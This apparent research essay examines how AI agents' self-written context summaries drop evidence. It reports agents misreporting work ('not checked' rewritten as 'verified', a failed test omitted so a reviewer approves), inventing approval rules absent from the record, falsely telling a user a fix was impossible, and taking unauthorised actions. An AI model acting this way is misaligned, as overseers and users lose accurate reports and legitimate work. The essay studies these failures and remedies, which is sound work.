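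Doubts can be lost too. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports that memory software rewrote a casual, hedged remark as a confident assertion with a date attached, which an agent then acted on. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) warns of summaries that turn "not checked" into "verified". In both cases the agent loses a defeater, like the museum visitor who forgets the sign about the red light.

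Agents can also invent limits in their summaries. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) gives an example of an agent whose summary turned a single rejection into a standing approval requirement that appeared nowhere in the record. The next instance of the agent reads such a summary as its own notes.

### Whether agents drop evidence against their own hypotheses

Most of these studies concern instructions and permissions. Few experiments directly test whether agents drop observations that contradict their working hypothesis, and whether their conclusions then change.

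The closest study of summaries alone is *KEEP-Bench* (Man, Wu and colleagues, 2026), in which models compressed documents of about 3,000 tokens. In some documents, long passages supported one or more answers to a question, while each minority view had a single sentence. The researchers told the models to cover all the views. On science questions, the best model kept every view in 69.9 per cent of cases, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 45.5 per cent. An agent's log can be similar, with pages of passed tests and one line about a failure. The comparison is limited, though, because a minority view need not contradict the majority, and these models were not defending their own hypothesis.

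Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, measured how much recent events affect what an agent does next. Their agent, running on the model MiniMax-M3, operated simulated applications. The researchers sampled its possible next actions with the full history and measured how far these changed under three kinds of shortened history. The difference was 0.149 when the latest events were kept word for word after an older summary, 0.233 when they were folded into a new summary, and 0.289 when they were left out. Compared with keeping the latest events word for word, summarising them increased the difference by about 60 per cent as much as leaving them out did.

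Those events included failed actions and surprises, but also many routine ones, so the figures don't show that unwelcome news is affected more than other news. They also don't show whether the summaries omitted the events or the agent made poor use of what remained.

Min and Chen come closer to studying counterevidence in their analysis of 35 failed runs. In 29 of them, the action that caused the failure carried out an entry in the summary. Nothing in the tool outputs supported 22 of these entries, and three contradicted an output the agent had already received. Those three are clear cases of a summary displacing contrary evidence, but they are few, and the analysis covered only failed runs.

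Whether evidence reaches the context affects the answer. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) includes questions on which stored facts conflict with another stored memory. Agents using the memory system Mem0 answered 70.0 per cent correctly when it retrieved only the facts, 36.4 per cent when it retrieved both, and 6.5 per cent when it retrieved only the conflicting memory. Asking "Are you sure?" tended to make the answers worse. However, the questions were not randomly assigned to these three groups, and the conflicting memory was not a conclusion the agent had reached itself.

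The closest thing to a direct test is a case study by Woolford and Suzuki. A user wanted to copy text from a terminal without picking up stray line breaks, and a Qwen model investigated whether an add-on could fix this. The model first doubted that an add-on could change how copying worked, then found a way and decided to use it. Compaction replaced its history before it had written any of the code, and afterwards the model told the user that the fix was impossible.

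The agent had found compelling evidence that the approach could work, lost it, and gone back to believing the approach was impossible, much as Swire-Thompson's participants went back to believing myths they had rejected a month earlier. Woolford and Suzuki restarted the session many times from just before the agent's context was compacted. The agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs without compaction, but in 13 of 35 runs with a summary written by the model. Of those 35 summaries, 26 contained a flat statement that the approach was impossible, and some agents mistakenly treated this as something they had confirmed themselves.

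When GPT-6.1 Terra took over the same session, the summaries did even more damage. All 20 described the earlier work as a finished investigation that had found no way to do the task, and the agent abandoned the plan every time.

This is striking evidence that an agent can lose its grounds for rejecting a belief and then return to the belief. It is weaker evidence that models selectively drop contrary observations. The agent had stated its decision only in its private reasoning, which the software does not show to the model that writes the summary. The researchers also chose the session because it had gone wrong. The relevant code was still there to read, and most of the agents that kept to the plan recovered the evidence from it.

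### An experiment that would settle it

Models can also discount contrary evidence that is still in the context, as Mythos 5 did. *DERELAB* (2026) found a significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. An agent that sticks to its hypothesis after compaction may therefore have either lost the contrary observation or discounted it.

An experiment could separate these possibilities. Experimenters would give a coding agent a program that keeps crashing and let it investigate until it settles on a hypothesis, say that the cache is to blame. They would then add one observation to its record, that the program also crashed with the cache switched off. In a matched set of runs, the agent would suspect the graphics driver instead, so the same sentence, in the same place, would fit its hypothesis. If the summaries omit the sentence more often when the agent blames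 the cache, they omit it because it contradicts the hypothesis.

To find out whether the loss changes the agent's conclusion, the experimenter could take a summary that omitted the observation, restore everything else to the moment of compaction, and continue from four different contexts:

1. the full history;
2. the summary as written;
3. the summary with the observation put back;
4. the summary with a neutral sentence of the same length added.

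If agents give up the hypothesis more often in condition 3 than in condition 4, losing the observation matters. If they keep it even with the full history, they are discounting the evidence. If they do much better with the full history than in condition 3, compaction has also removed something else that helps them. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* uses similar replays to study invented permissions, so the method is practical. The experiment should also include cases in which the agent can't repeat the observation, because an agent that can repeat it might just rediscover what it had lost.

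### What a later self can weigh

Even without that experiment, we can see that selective loss requires no motive, since a model can forget which folder to leave alone without wanting to. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that it needs the constraints only to continue correctly. Observations that contradict the model's beliefs may be lost for the same reason. For example, an agent that is about to rewrite the cache can take that step without remembering the evidence that the cache is not at fault.

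When an AI agent summarises its own work, it limits the evidence it can consider later. The official who shredded her records did this deliberately, but an agent does it whenever its context fills up. The agent may then reason well from the summary and still reach the wrong conclusion because the summary left out relevant evidence.

The agent may also not know that anything is missing. *KVMem* (2026) states formally that two different histories can produce the same summary, so the summary alone cannot show which one occurred. Like Gloria, the agent should allow for the chance that bad news was lost. If a failure was as likely as not, and would have had a 48 per cent chance of being kept in the summary, then a summary that mentions no failure should leave the agent only about 66 per cent confident that there was none. In practice agents can be much more trusting. One of Woolford and Suzuki's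 agents wrote "Now I have the complete context" after recovering parts of its old history that lacked the crucial conclusions.

A reviewer who reads only the summary also misses whatever it omits. If it lists twelve passed tests and leaves out the one that failed, she may reasonably approve the program, though the agent's confidence gives her no independent reason to do so. She can test the finished program herself and, if the full log survives, search it, which the agent may not do. The danger is greatest when she can do neither, or when the summary omits a fact about how the agent did the work, since a program that runs perfectly may still contain copied code.

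How often this happens will depend on the model, and newer ones may lose less.

### Keeping, checking and warning

One remedy is to keep important information outside the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model copy any constraints from each user message into a list and attach the list after every compaction. The list contained over 90 per cent of the constraints. On questions with two possible answers, agents with the list chose the answer that respected the constraint 93 to 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 54 per cent without it.

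This works partly because constraints are easy to find. They come from the user, whose messages are usually a small part of the record. Observations that contradict the agent's beliefs are harder to find because they are scattered through thousands of lines of tool output, and which observations qualify depends on what the agent believes at the time.

*Semantic Context Handoff with On-Demand Evidence for Long-Horizon Agents* (Zheng, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a way of shortening context that is better suited to keeping evidence. The agent keeps a short statement of its facts, hypotheses and tasks, while an archive stores every action and result. Each conclusion links to the observations behind it. If a new failure occurs, or the agent reopens a finished task, the software brings the original observations back into the context. On 150 software-repair tasks, this agent had a success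 rate of 86.9 per cent, compared with 80.0 per cent for a version that brought back evidence only for conclusions and tasks that were still active, at about the same cost.

The improvement is substantial, but the software may not open the archive when the agent most needs it. If a mistaken conclusion never causes a visible failure, the software is less likely to reopen old evidence. The archive also links conclusions to the observations that led to them, so an observation that the model never connected with anything may be retrieved only if it happens to share a file name or some words with the agent's current notes.

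Keeping everything in the context can also hurt performance. *EarthVerse* (2026) tested agents on problems in earth science and found that those with a long but limited history scored 13.66 points higher than those with a heavily compressed history, and 5.27 points higher than those with the full history. Agents with the full history sometimes reused numbers and hypotheses that they had already rejected. The study recommends a compact list of current claims, with their sources and any unresolved conflicts. A record of counterevidence would similarly have to show which objections the agent had answered, or the agent would reconsider those along with the unanswered ones.

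Checking a summary against its source can remove unsupported entries, but it can't restore what the summary left out. Min and Chen had a separate model look for the source of each entry and delete entries that had none. The share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts rose by 2.1 to 8.9 per cent. But if a summary correctly listed twelve passing tests and omitted a failure, it would survive this check unchanged, and the reader might trust it more for having been checked. To catch the missing failure, the checker would have to go through the record and see whether each important result appears in the summary, which would require somebody to decide which results were important.

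Labels have the same limitation. When Zhan and colleagues labelled each note with its source's level of authority, unauthorised actions fell from 16.9 per cent to zero, and agents completed as many legitimate tasks as before. However, the labels did not help with claims that the notes had omitted.

Finally, the software can tell the agent what compaction removed. Woolford and Suzuki's own method kept all of the agent's visible messages and added notices listing the kinds of content dropped, with a warning that earlier claims needed checking and instructions for searching the old history. The agent kept to its plan in 24 of 35 runs with these notices and in 20 of 35 without them. The difference is not statistically significant, though the study could have detected only a large effect.

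The notices did change what agents searched for. With them, agents made 37 searches, 8 of which were about earlier decisions. Six of those 8 returned the original plan, and five of the six agents that received it adopted it immediately and carried it out. Without the notices, agents also made 37 searches, but none were about the plan.

A general warning that something was left out may help somewhat, but it is like telling Gloria that she has forgotten something about last spring. She would know to look, but not where or for what. A notice that one test failed, with its location in the log, would be more useful. It would take only one line, but a model able to write it could have included the failure in the summary in the first place.
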